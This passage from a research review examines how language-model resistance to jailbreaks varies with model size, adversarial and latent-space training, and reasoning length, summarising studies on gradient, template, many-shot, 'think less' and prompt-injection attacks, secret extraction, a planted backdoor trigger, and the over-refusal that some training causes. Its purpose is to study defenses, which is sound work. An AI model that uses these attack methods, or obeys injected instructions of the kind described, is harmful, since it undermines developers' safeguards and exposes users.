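where each *N* is a number of parameters and each *L* a number of tokens. The second term is the cost of having an automated judge check the answer. A gradient step costs far more, because the attacker also tests 128 candidate changes to the added string, and each test runs the target model again.

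If the gradient attack had needed the same number of steps at every model size, its compute could have risen at most about 14-fold. This is because running the target takes more compute as its parameters increase, while running the judge takes a fixed amount. The attack's compute actually rose 20-fold, so it must also have needed at least about 1.4 times as many steps. The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore harder to fool with this attack, but most of the added compute came from running a bigger model.

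The 2.8-fold rise in the template figure is harder to divide between extra steps and more compute per step. If the judge, a fixed model with 8 billion parameters, accounts for nearly all of the compute in a step, then enlarging the target barely changes the compute per step, and the rise reflects extra steps. If the judge's share is smaller, more compute per step could explain the whole rise. The published numbers are too inconsistent to determine which explanation is right. A judge of that size reading 1,800 tokens, the low end of the stated range, would use about 29 trillion operations on one verdict, which is more than the 8.2 trillion reported for the whole attack on the smallest model.

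Including the judge's compute also exaggerates the contrast between the attacks. An attacker who read the answers personally wouldn't need a judge. The template attack would then take at least 14 times as much compute on a model 14 times as large, assuming answers of similar length and no fewer steps. The success rates are a better guide to robustness here, and they support a milder version of the same conclusion. Size reduced the success of the gradient attack from 99% to 73% but left the template attack at 94%.

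Even the 73% is not an upper limit, since the attack ran for only ten steps and researchers often run it for hundreds. The attacks also use very little compute. Based on Howe and colleagues' estimate of the training data, 400 trillion operations is roughly a billionth of what it took to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Families in which middle-sized models do worst

Robustness doesn't always move in one direction as models grow. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models from 13 families, using each open model's weights to tune attacks to it. In three families, vulnerability peaked at an intermediate size: 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in the newer Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Google's Gemma 3.

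The researchers also took attacks tuned on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tried them unchanged on the others. Putting the two sets of results side by side makes the peak look less impressive:

| Qwen2.5 model | Success of attacks tuned on that model | Success of attacks tuned on the 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 19.8% | 40.5% |
| 3 billion | 51.2% | 29.9% |
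| 7 billion | 57.8% | 31.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.6% | – |
| 32 billion | 26.4% | 48.4% |

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, has one of the lowest attack success rates in the middle column (26.4%), probably at least in part because the search for attacks on it worked poorly. If the search works properly, attacks tuned to a model should do at least as well as borrowed ones, but borrowed attacks succeeded against this model almost twice as often as attacks tuned to it. A second set of borrowed attacks, from a different branch of the same search, succeeded 64.6% of the time. A poor search probably also explains at least part of the dip at 1.5 billion parameters.

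Some of the irregularity may still be real. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that size could affect both how well a model follows an elaborate disguise, which would help attackers, and how well it infers the intent behind the disguise, which would help the defender. Vulnerability could therefore rise and then fall with size. They didn't test this idea, and they warn against inferring a specific threshold from their results.

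Differences in training are another possible cause, because models in a family don't always receive the same safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that training can matter more than size. They attacked an open 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of its training. The template attack needed 9.2 trillion operations to reach 50% risk against the base model, 52.4 trillion after the first stage of training as an assistant, and 25.7 trillion after the last stage. The first increase was nearly sixfold, about twice the increase they measured between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

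### Larger models learn faster from bad examples

Larger models have been more vulnerable to at least one kind of attack. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but 256 worked consistently. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on every model they tried, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

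The attack relies on in-context learning. With *n* examples, the probability *P* of a harmful answer followed

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left side shrinks toward zero as the harmful answer becomes more likely. *C* sets how resistant the model is at the start, *α* is how fast it learns from the examples, and the left side can't fall below *K*.

Anil and colleagues fitted this curve to five sizes of model in the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining. Larger models tended to have a larger *α* and to need fewer examples. Anthropic didn't give the parameter counts, so we don't know how fast *α* grows with size, but even modest differences in *α* can matter. For example, if *K* were zero and *α* were 0.25 for a small model and 0.5 for a large one, reducing the left side to a tenth of its value would take 10,000 times as many examples against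 the small model and 100 times as many against the large one.

Safety training raised *C* but left *α* about the same, even when the training data included attacks of this type. The attack therefore still works but needs more examples, and the increase is smaller for a model that learns faster. In the invented example, if *C* doubles, the attacker needs 16 times as many examples against the small model but only 4 times as many against the large one.

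Similar curves appeared on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, and larger models often learned faster there too. The vulnerability may therefore be hard to remove without weakening a model's useful ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Howe and colleagues credit a similar ability for the steady improvement on StrongREJECT. Larger models seem to learn more from each example, whether a developer supplies it during safety training or an attacker supplies it in the prompt.

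A defense can work without changing how fast the model learns. Anil and colleagues also tried placing warnings about jailbreaks before and after the incoming prompt. This cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2% for deception-related requests with 205 examples in the prompt. They didn't measure whether the warnings made the model less useful.

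## Experiments that train models of different sizes against attacks

Larger models may become harder to jailbreak because they benefit more from safety training. Training models of several sizes against the same attacks can test this explanation. Howe and colleagues ran such a test with the classifiers from their experiments on model size, using the same range of Pythia models and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

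### The training loop

In each round of adversarial training for the spam classifier, the researchers pick 200 emails from the training set and run the gradient attack, GCG, on each one against the current model. The attack adds ten tokens of gibberish to the end of each email. The attacked emails go into a pool with their correct labels. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 clean emails it has already seen. The next round starts with new attacks on the updated model.

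As the pool of attacked emails grows, the training mix shifts from 200 attacked and 800 clean emails in the first round to 800 attacked and 200 clean from the fourth round on. Once the pool holds more than 800 emails, the selection favors recent attacks and those that cause the largest errors. The attacks also get stronger, from 8 GCG steps per email at the start of training to 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops working on a model that has trained against it.

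On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, even though the test attacks ran for 128 steps, twice as long as any in training. Further rounds cut the rate to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean examples usually stayed level or rose, so the spam classifier can't have become robust just by labeling everything as spam.

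Small amounts of adversarial training reduced attack success. Before this training, an attack on the spam task that used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

### Fewer examples, more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation in total, because each example takes more computation to attack and to train on with a bigger model.

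Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put numbers on this by reanalyzing the data that Howe and colleagues had released, with a method registered in advance. The analysis covers eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures how much adversarial training each spam classifier needed before the attack success rate fell to 10% and stayed there at the next check. If *N* is the number of parameters, then

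$$\text{examples needed}\propto N^{-0.42},\qquad \text{compute needed}\propto N^{0.60}.$$

A model ten times larger therefore needs about 38% as many examples but four times as much compute. Pretraining a Pythia model ten times larger takes ten times the compute, so the compute needed for robustness falls as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. For the three other tasks that Canale analyzed, the compute exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49.

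The comparison probably makes small models look worse than they are. Howe and colleagues wanted to spend similar amounts of compute at every size, so they trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, increasing the attacks from 8 steps to 64 over the course of each model's training. By round five, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks, while the smallest was training against attacks of about 13 steps. Canale points out that this plausibly inflates the compute figures for small models. The four smallest models all trained for 60 rounds, and the compute exponent for them alone is 0.25, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

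Larger models may also need fewer examples because they start out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that large and small models improved at similar rates, so large models that started out more robust stayed ahead but didn't widen their lead. Suppose each round of training halves the odds of a successful attack on both a large model and a small one. If attacks on the small model succeed 90% of the time at first, it needs eight rounds to bring that below 5%. If attacks on the large model succeed 50% of the time at first, it needs five. The large model uses fewer examples even though it learns no more from each one. This weakens Howe and colleagues' explanation for the steady improvement on StrongREJECT.

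### What carries over to a different attack

Howe and colleagues also tested their trained classifiers on attacks that hadn't appeared in training.

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against the weaker BEAST attack. A model's resistance to BEAST rose in proportion to its resistance to GCG, and its size did not affect how well the protection transferred.

Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one, and here small models gained more than large ones. After training against random strings, GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models had been failing for simple reasons, which training on any odd-looking string could help to fix. In Canale's reanalysis, training on random strings did not lower GCG's success rate to 10% for any model, and the lowest rate on each of the four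 tasks was between 15% and 35%.

Larger models were better at resisting the gibberish when it appeared in a position not used in training. In training, it always came at the end of the email. When the researchers inserted it nine-tenths of the way through instead, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. On the harder harmlessness task, the resistance of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, didn't transfer to the new position.

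Training didn't reliably protect models of any size when the gibberish came at the beginning of the text. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers ran the test only once per model. Changing the start of a text forces the model to reprocess everything after it, so this attack takes much more compute.

Howe and colleagues see these results as points on one scale, where larger models generalize further from their training, but only up to a limit. A classifier that had learned to judge the email and ignore gibberish would ignore it anywhere in the text, but these classifiers failed when it was at the beginning. They seem to have learned something closer to discounting the end of the text, and the larger ones seem to have counted more of the text as the end.

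### Ten doublings on each side

If *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* is the attack compute needed for a fixed success rate, an offense-defense slope of *s* means that

$$A = c\,D^{\,s},$$

where *c* sets the height of the line on logarithmic axes. Howe and colleagues plotted these lines for a success rate of 2% and found a slope below 1 at every model size.

Even a slope slightly below 1 matters, because its effect compounds with each doubling of compute. The table uses invented slopes to show the effect after both sides double their compute ten times, which multiplies it by 1,024. The last column assumes that the odds of success rise in proportion to the attacker's surplus.

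| Slope | Attack compute needed to stay at 2% | Attacker's surplus | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | none | 2% |
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | 4-fold | about 8% |
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 32-fold | about 40% |

The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack's method or the position of its text differed from those used in training.

Earlier results had looked better for the defender. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk by one of the study's co-authors, Gleave (2024) described the compute needed for an attack as rising in proportion to the compute used for defense, a slope of 1. Gleave still thought the attacker had a large advantage, because the defender was using orders of magnitude more compute.

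### Could larger models tip the balance?

A slope below 1 applies when a developer keeps training the same model, but moving to a larger model shifts the whole line. In the plot for the spam task, larger models' lines lie higher and further to the left, so the same share of pretraining compute gives them more resistance. Howe and colleagues infer that if this continues, a large enough model would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, even though each line has a slope below 1.

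The inference is valid, but adversarial training uses far more compute than an attack. In Howe and colleagues' plot for the spam task, adversarial training takes roughly a ten-thousandth to a hundredth of pretraining compute, while an attack on one email takes roughly a hundred-millionth to a millionth. Even the least adversarial training therefore uses about a hundred times as much compute as the largest attack.

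Canale's exponent gives a rough idea of how fast larger models might close that gap. For Pythia, an attack with a fixed number of steps uses the same share of pretraining compute at every model size, while the share needed to train the model to resist it falls as *N*^(−0.40). At that rate, a model would have to be 100,000 times larger to close a hundredfold gap. Canale's 95% interval for the exponent gives a range from about 3,000 to about a billion times larger. These figures are not forecasts, because they mix a 10% target with a 2% one and extend the trend far beyond the data. They suggest that the crossing point is out of reach for this method unless the trend gets steeper or the training takes much less compute.

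It's also unclear how much the defender would gain at the crossing point, because the developer trains the model only once, while every attack uses more compute. If training uses 10,000 times as much compute as one attack, more than 10,000 attacks will together use more than the developer did, and a popular product could face far more than that. In that sense the defender may already be ahead. But that total doesn't matter to someone who wants a single harmful answer. For a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters, a millionth of pretraining compute is about 10¹⁶ operations, which one data-center chip can perform in a couple of minutes.

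Attackers may be able to avoid the extra compute needed to attack a large model by developing the attack on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient attack on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, then tried the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times its size. The strings worked on 15% of harmful requests, a low rate that leveled off quickly as the search continued. However, the compute needed for the search depends on the small model and wouldn't increase if the target were larger, so comparisons based on attacking the target directly can overstate how much protection size gives.

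Finally, all the slopes come from classifiers choosing between two labels, and from attacks that add short strings to a text. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole request gives the attacker much more freedom, and a chat model can respond in many more ways than a classifier. Gleave expected that enough adversarial training could eliminate attacks that use odd strings, but that attacks resembling social engineering might become a bigger problem as models become more capable. Gleave also noted that more capable models are more worth attacking, so attackers may not be deterred even if attacks take more resources.

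### Safety training that isn't aimed at gibberish

Chat models get most of their safety training in other forms, and more of it doesn't always make them harder to jailbreak. One example is Tulu 3, which Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked at successive stages of its training. The model first learns to imitate good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, through direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems.

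They also compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. The table shows the success rates of the gradient, rewriting and template attacks on 200 HarmBench requests after ten steps.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before these stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
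| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Tulu 3 was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, and both later training stages undid some of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO overfitted the model to a fixed set of preferences containing few attacks, and that the final stage made careful refusals less of a priority by rewarding correct results. These explanations are plausible but untested. The results also can't rule out that the fine-tuned model refused more requests of every kind, because none of the three attacks measures over-refusal.

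The pattern doesn't seem to be limited to Tulu 3. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that small models with supervised fine-tuning alone were usually 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts that also had DPO.

SafeRL resisted the rewriting attack better than the original model did and the template attack slightly better, but the gradient attack succeeded almost twice as often against it. SafeRL was trained on attacks in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces strings that no person would write. Howe and colleagues' classifiers also lost their protection when an attack differed too much from the training examples, but SafeRL did worse, becoming more vulnerable than the original model.

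The added protection also varied by topic. Reaching a 50% success rate with the template attack took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attacks on SafeRL produced more successes per unit of compute than attacks on the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is probably because safety training sets cover some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

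Neither comparison varies model size. Canale varied it in a second experiment, which applied one training recipe to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters but targeted unwanted behavior other than jailbreaks. Canale trained a small add-on for each model, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and counted how many examples it took to bring the behavior below a set rate.

The clearest result came from questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and similar dispositions. Before safety training, the models gave risky answers 37% to 48% of the time whatever their size, so the larger models did not start out safer. The number of examples needed still fell with model size as *N*^(−0.52), so the 72-billion-parameter model needed about a thirteenth as many as the smallest. This is better evidence than the spam results that larger models can learn more from each example of safety training.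 However, most of the reduction occurred among the smaller models, and when Canale repeated the test on the Qwen3 family, the result depended on the smallest model.

Larger models needed fewer training examples to reduce false answers to factual questions, largely because they already gave far fewer before training. The number of examples needed was roughly inversely proportional to model size, with an exponent of about −0.9. When the target was instead to halve each model's own initial rate of false answers, the exponent shrank to about −0.4 and was no longer clearly different from zero. A third test, on models that agree with whatever view the user has expressed, was inconclusive.

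Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the model output a fixed hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Whether the safety training included the trigger mattered far more than model size. When it did, between 128 and 256 examples removed the behavior at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. When it didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest. The setup made removal harder because the backdoor sat in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not change.

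### Training against changes inside the model

Searching for attack text is slow, and much of the cost of adversarial training comes from it. Latent-space methods avoid the search by attacking the numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can vary continuously, like the pixels of an image, so gradients can find a damaging change quickly. If *E*(*x*) stands for the embeddings of a harmful request *x*, the attack looks for

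$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\log P\big(\text{harmful answer}\mid E(x)+\delta\big),$$

which is the small shift δ, no larger than ε, that makes a harmful answer most likely. The developer then trains the model to refuse anyway. Some versions shift the numbers in later layers of the model instead. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) credits this approach with making large-scale adversarial training of language models practical.

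According to *MixAT* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on GCG strings cost about $192 in computing time, while a latent-space method cost about $8. Howe and colleagues suggest that cheaper training of this kind could change the offense-defense slope in the defender's favor.

Most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text a person could type, so a model that resists them may not resist real prompts. MixAT therefore rewords each request first, then shifts the embeddings of the reworded versions. As in Howe and colleagues' loop, it helps to keep attacking the current model as it trains. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model roughly doubled the attacks' success rate, from 12.5% to 25% on one model and from 25% to 52.5% on another.

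Very few studies of these methods compare model sizes. *MixAT* includes one pair from the same family, the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The attacker could send the plain request or use any of six attacks, and a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of these worked. The last two columns give the share of XSTest's 250 harmless questions that the models answered.

| Training | Attack success, 14B | Attack success, 32B | Harmless questions answered, 14B | Harmless questions answered, 32B |
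|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Shifted embeddings | 92.5% | 82.5% | 52.4% | 42.0% |
| Reworded requests | 85.0% | 100% | 71.6% | 92.0% |
| Both combined | 15.0% | 7.5% | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The larger model did better with the combined method, but the difference between 15% and 7.5% is only three of the 40 harmful requests tested. With rewording alone, the larger model did worse. Two model sizes and 40 requests are too few to establish a trend.

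The increase in over-refusal is much clearer. Both models answered almost every harmless question before training but fewer than half after the combined method, so some of their new robustness probably came from refusing anything that looked suspicious. The classifiers in Howe and colleagues' experiments showed no comparable side effect, so their favorable results may not hold for chat models trained in the same way.

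Circuit breakers, a related defense, train a model to disrupt its internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. No published experiment seems to test them across a range of model sizes.

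## Experiments that give a model more time to reason

A developer can let a model reason for longer before it answers, without changing its weights. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models. They lengthened the reasoning with the same setting that improves the models' performance on ordinary tasks. They did no adversarial training on the test tasks and gave the models no information about the attacks. They also varied the strength of each attack to see how much extra reasoning it took to cancel out a stronger one.

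### Tasks with one right answer

Much of the testing used mathematics problems, because it is clear whether an attack on one has worked. The problems were additions, multiplications and questions from MATH, a standard collection of harder problems. Each prompt contained a problem and an instruction to ignore everything between two tags. The attacker controlled the text between the tags and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven.

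The simplest attack was the many-shot method, which filled the ignored section with examples of the wrong behavior. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer.

A published reasoning trace shows how this can happen. The prompt contained 22 examples that all ended in 42. The model first considers continuing the pattern, then works out that the examples are all inside the section it has to ignore. It multiplies 66 by 53 and correctly answers 3,498. The prompt contains everything the model needs to apply the rule, and no reasonable reading of the rule makes 42 the right answer. A longer trace gives the model more chances to recognize that the rule excludes the examples.

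In some tests the attack success rate rose before it fell as reasoning time increased, most clearly when the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer. If the problem is 12 × 13, the model has to work out 156 and then multiply it by seven to get 1,092. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. A low success rate at the shortest setting can therefore reflect inability rather than robustness.

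The team also used a second language model as an attacker, which had up to 25 tries and adapted after each failure. Attacks again succeeded less often when the defender reasoned for longer, but part of this association could come from how the researchers measured compute. They added up the defender's compute over the whole run, until the first success or the last try, so runs in which attacks kept failing lasted longer and used more compute. The many-shot results don't have this problem.

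The strongest attack was a white-box attack that replaced words with embeddings tuned by gradients, much like the attacks developers use in latent-space training. Without limits, these embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times the normal size, and a few were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. Even so, extra reasoning helped the models resist on nearly all the tasks. They struggled most when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Longer reasoning also helped when the embeddings were capped at normal size, but attacks with enough embeddings still succeeded at the reasoning lengths tested.

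Results were similar on less artificial tasks, including an internal OpenAI test of unambiguous rules from the company's specification for its models and the web-page test with an injected instruction to write "COMPROMISED". In the web-page test, longer reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. The rate also approached zero when the model read a series of web results with the injection in the last one.

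The team also tested a version of o1 that accepts images on photographs with small changes meant to fool a different company's model. Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on both the altered and the unaltered photographs, so at least part of the gain may come from better recognition in general. The altered photographs were also a fixed set that nobody had adapted to o1.

### Harmful requests

The evidence on jailbreaks is more mixed. Zaremba and colleagues first combined 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreaks. For each request, they averaged the safety scores of the worst tenth of the responses, which approximates an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best. This average improved almost steadily as the models reasoned for longer.

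Longer reasoning made little difference against an adaptive attacker, which could write new prompts. The attacker received a harmful request and could use any wording that might draw out relevant information. It succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the test rather than to a failure of robustness. Early on, the attacker tried removing any sign of bad intent from the request, and much of the information had both harmless and harmful uses. Answering the reworded request may therefore comply with OpenAI's policy, but the judge compares the answer with the original request and can still count the attack as a success.

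One example is a question about how people plagiarized academic work in the past. The model gave a general description of copying and paraphrasing without credit, and the judge counted this as help with wrongdoing. Putting requests into the past tense also raised the success rate of the many-shot attack from under 5% to as much as 25%, and longer reasoning didn't seem to help.

This explanation is plausible for general information like that, but an attacker who gets useful information from an innocent-looking question has still succeeded, even if the answer broke no rule. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a rule to a disguised case, but it won't stop the model from giving an answer that the rule permits.

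### Forty human attackers

OpenAI also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They tried to get responses that broke its policies on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm. The attackers didn't know which level they were attacking, and the organizers randomized the order and rotated people between batches. The attackers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The team then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

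| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

On average, the attackers needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The three middle levels are practically indistinguishable because each average is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of working, each average would have a standard error of about 22%. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but not precisely measured.

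The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because the lowest level was tested only on prompts that had worked against higher levels, and the highest level only on prompts that had worked against lower ones. Even if this didn't bias the results, reasoning beyond level 3 hardly changed the success rate.

These results are less encouraging than the arithmetic ones. Longer reasoning made attacks harder to find, but people still found 20 that worked at every level. Needing twice as many attempts may deter a casual user, but it is a small obstacle for someone who can automate the work.

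### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If longer reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack. They took a "think less" prompt that human testers had found and added it to a many-shot attack with 64 examples. The prompt substantially reduced how much o1-mini reasoned and made the attack more successful. It worked less well on o1-preview, though the team warns that other prompts might succeed.

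Developers can monitor for this attack because unusually short reasoning traces are easy to detect. The team also checked whether their other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning. In most cases the amount of reasoning hardly changed, and in some it increased.

Very long reasoning traces can also be a warning sign. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. The team found that the model was stuck in unproductive loops in some of these traces. The extra length may not have caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could lead to both a long trace and a wrong answer. But some attackers lengthen the reasoning on purpose, and Fortune (2025) reported a study in which the attack success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning.

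### Smaller open models

Zaremba and colleagues studied only OpenAI's own models and gave few details of how they lengthened the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families.

The researchers controlled the length of the trace directly, with a method called budget forcing. When a trace reached its limit, they inserted text that made the model answer immediately. If a trace was about to end early, they added "Wait" to make the model continue. The limits ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

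In the prompt-injection test, the model had to follow a main instruction and ignore an unrelated one placed in the accompanying data. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, ignored the unrelated instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In another test, attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, and QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%. Most of the other models also improved on both tests.

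Longer reasoning barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length. The requests covered 45 categories and were not disguised, so the test measures willingness to refuse rather than resistance to jailbreaks. Much like Zaremba and colleagues, Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle.

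The tests also used different prompts. In the injection test, the researchers explicitly told the model not to follow any instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to this directive, because a longer reasoning trace gives the model more room to recognize and follow it. The result therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that small open models get better at following a stated security rule when they reason for longer.

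### When the attacker can read the reasoning

All these results are based only on the final answer. Many companies hide the reasoning trace, but anyone running an open model can read it, and some commercial services have shown it. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the traces, counting a failure if the forbidden material appeared there, regardless of the final answer.

On this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. For a 14-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek R1 series, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its resistance to secret extraction fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20% to 40%.

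Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with a short probability argument. Let *E*<sub>*L*</sub> be the event that at least one forbidden token appears in the first *L* tokens of the trace. Any trace that has already failed by token *L* has also failed by token *L* + 1, so

$$\Pr[E_L]\le\Pr[E_{L+1}].$$

If every token also carries a risk of at least *p*, whatever came before it, then

$$\Pr[E_L]\ge 1-(1-p)^L,$$

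which is the repeated-attempts formula with tokens in place of attempts. With a risk of one in 10,000 per token, the chance of a failure is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

The first inequality is hard to dispute because, under budget forcing, a trace that stops at 100 tokens is the opening of one that could have run to 16,000. If the test is whether a secret appears anywhere in the trace, lengthening the trace cannot improve the result on average. The experiment was therefore bound to show a decline or no change on such a test, and its main contribution is to measure the size of the decline.

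The second inequality is less certain, because the risk per token may not stay constant. Once a model recognizes an attack in its trace, the risk in the rest of the trace could drop almost to zero. The chance of failure would then level off instead of approaching 100%.

Wu and colleagues point out that how much a bad trace matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who injects instructions into a web page usually wants to change the final output, so the attack does little damage if the model considers the instruction in its trace and then rejects it. Someone trying to extract a password has succeeded as soon as it appears in a readable trace. A harmful request also succeeds if a readable trace contains detailed instructions that the final answer leaves out.

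Hiding the trace is only a partial solution because some models can use tools while they reason, and an action taken partway through has consequences even if nobody reads the trace. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools by writing commands in their traces. As the reasoning limit for one Phi model rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, its resistance to injected commands fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so this shows only that the risk is possible.

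Attackers can also get a model to reveal a hidden trace. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to do this at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Harmful requests scattered through long texts

A harmful request can also be hidden in a long document. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into pieces, none of which stated the whole request. They scattered the pieces through text from old books and ended with a neutral question. To give a harmful answer, the model first had to work out what the pieces meant together.

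The researchers varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the share of safe responses.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

When the model saw only the pieces of the request, without surrounding text, medium reasoning effort gave almost the full safety benefit. When the pieces were in long documents, safety continued to improve at high effort but remained below the low-effort result for the pieces alone. In the main experiment, 98% of the model's responses were safe when the request appeared whole in a document of the same length.

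The scoring was also lenient. An automated judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, which meant the response fulfilled the harmful goal, counted as unsafe. Some responses counted as safe may therefore have given partial help.

Fu and colleagues looked more closely at the smaller GPT-oss-20b, using 16,000-token documents. They sorted its unsafe responses into those where it didn't recognize the harm and those where it gave a warning but complied anyway.

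| Effort | Average length of trace | Safe | Harm not recognized | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the gain came from the model recognizing harm that it had missed at low effort. The model also warned and then complied less often, but this drop was much smaller. Fu and colleagues note that this breakdown describes the traces and doesn't prove that better recognition was the only cause.

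The returns diminish, but more steeply per character than per doubling of length. Going from low to medium effort added about 1,600 characters and 53 percentage points of safety, while going from medium to high added about 1,900 characters and only 16 points. Each extra character therefore added about a quarter as much safety in the second step. But the first step was more than two and a half doublings and the second was only one, so the gain per doubling fell only from about 20 points to 16. The per-character comparison matters to a developer who pays for every token, while the per-doubling comparison suggests that the benefit had not run out at the highest setting.

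These results suggest that extra reasoning can help even when the prompt contains no safety rule, as in this test. The requests were of the usual harmful kind, but the harm was hidden rather than debatable, so the model could recognize it by working out what the pieces meant.

### Results on newer models

Results from later tests range from near-complete protection to a large increase in vulnerability. In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) tried one single-prompt jailbreak on several models with different amounts of reasoning, using 520 harmful requests. The table compares the attack's success rate at the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

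| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning | Tokens of reasoning at the highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 98.7% | 0.2% | 3,843 |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | about 51.5% | 3,825 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 76.3% | over 1,600 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% | 95.2% | over 2,400 |

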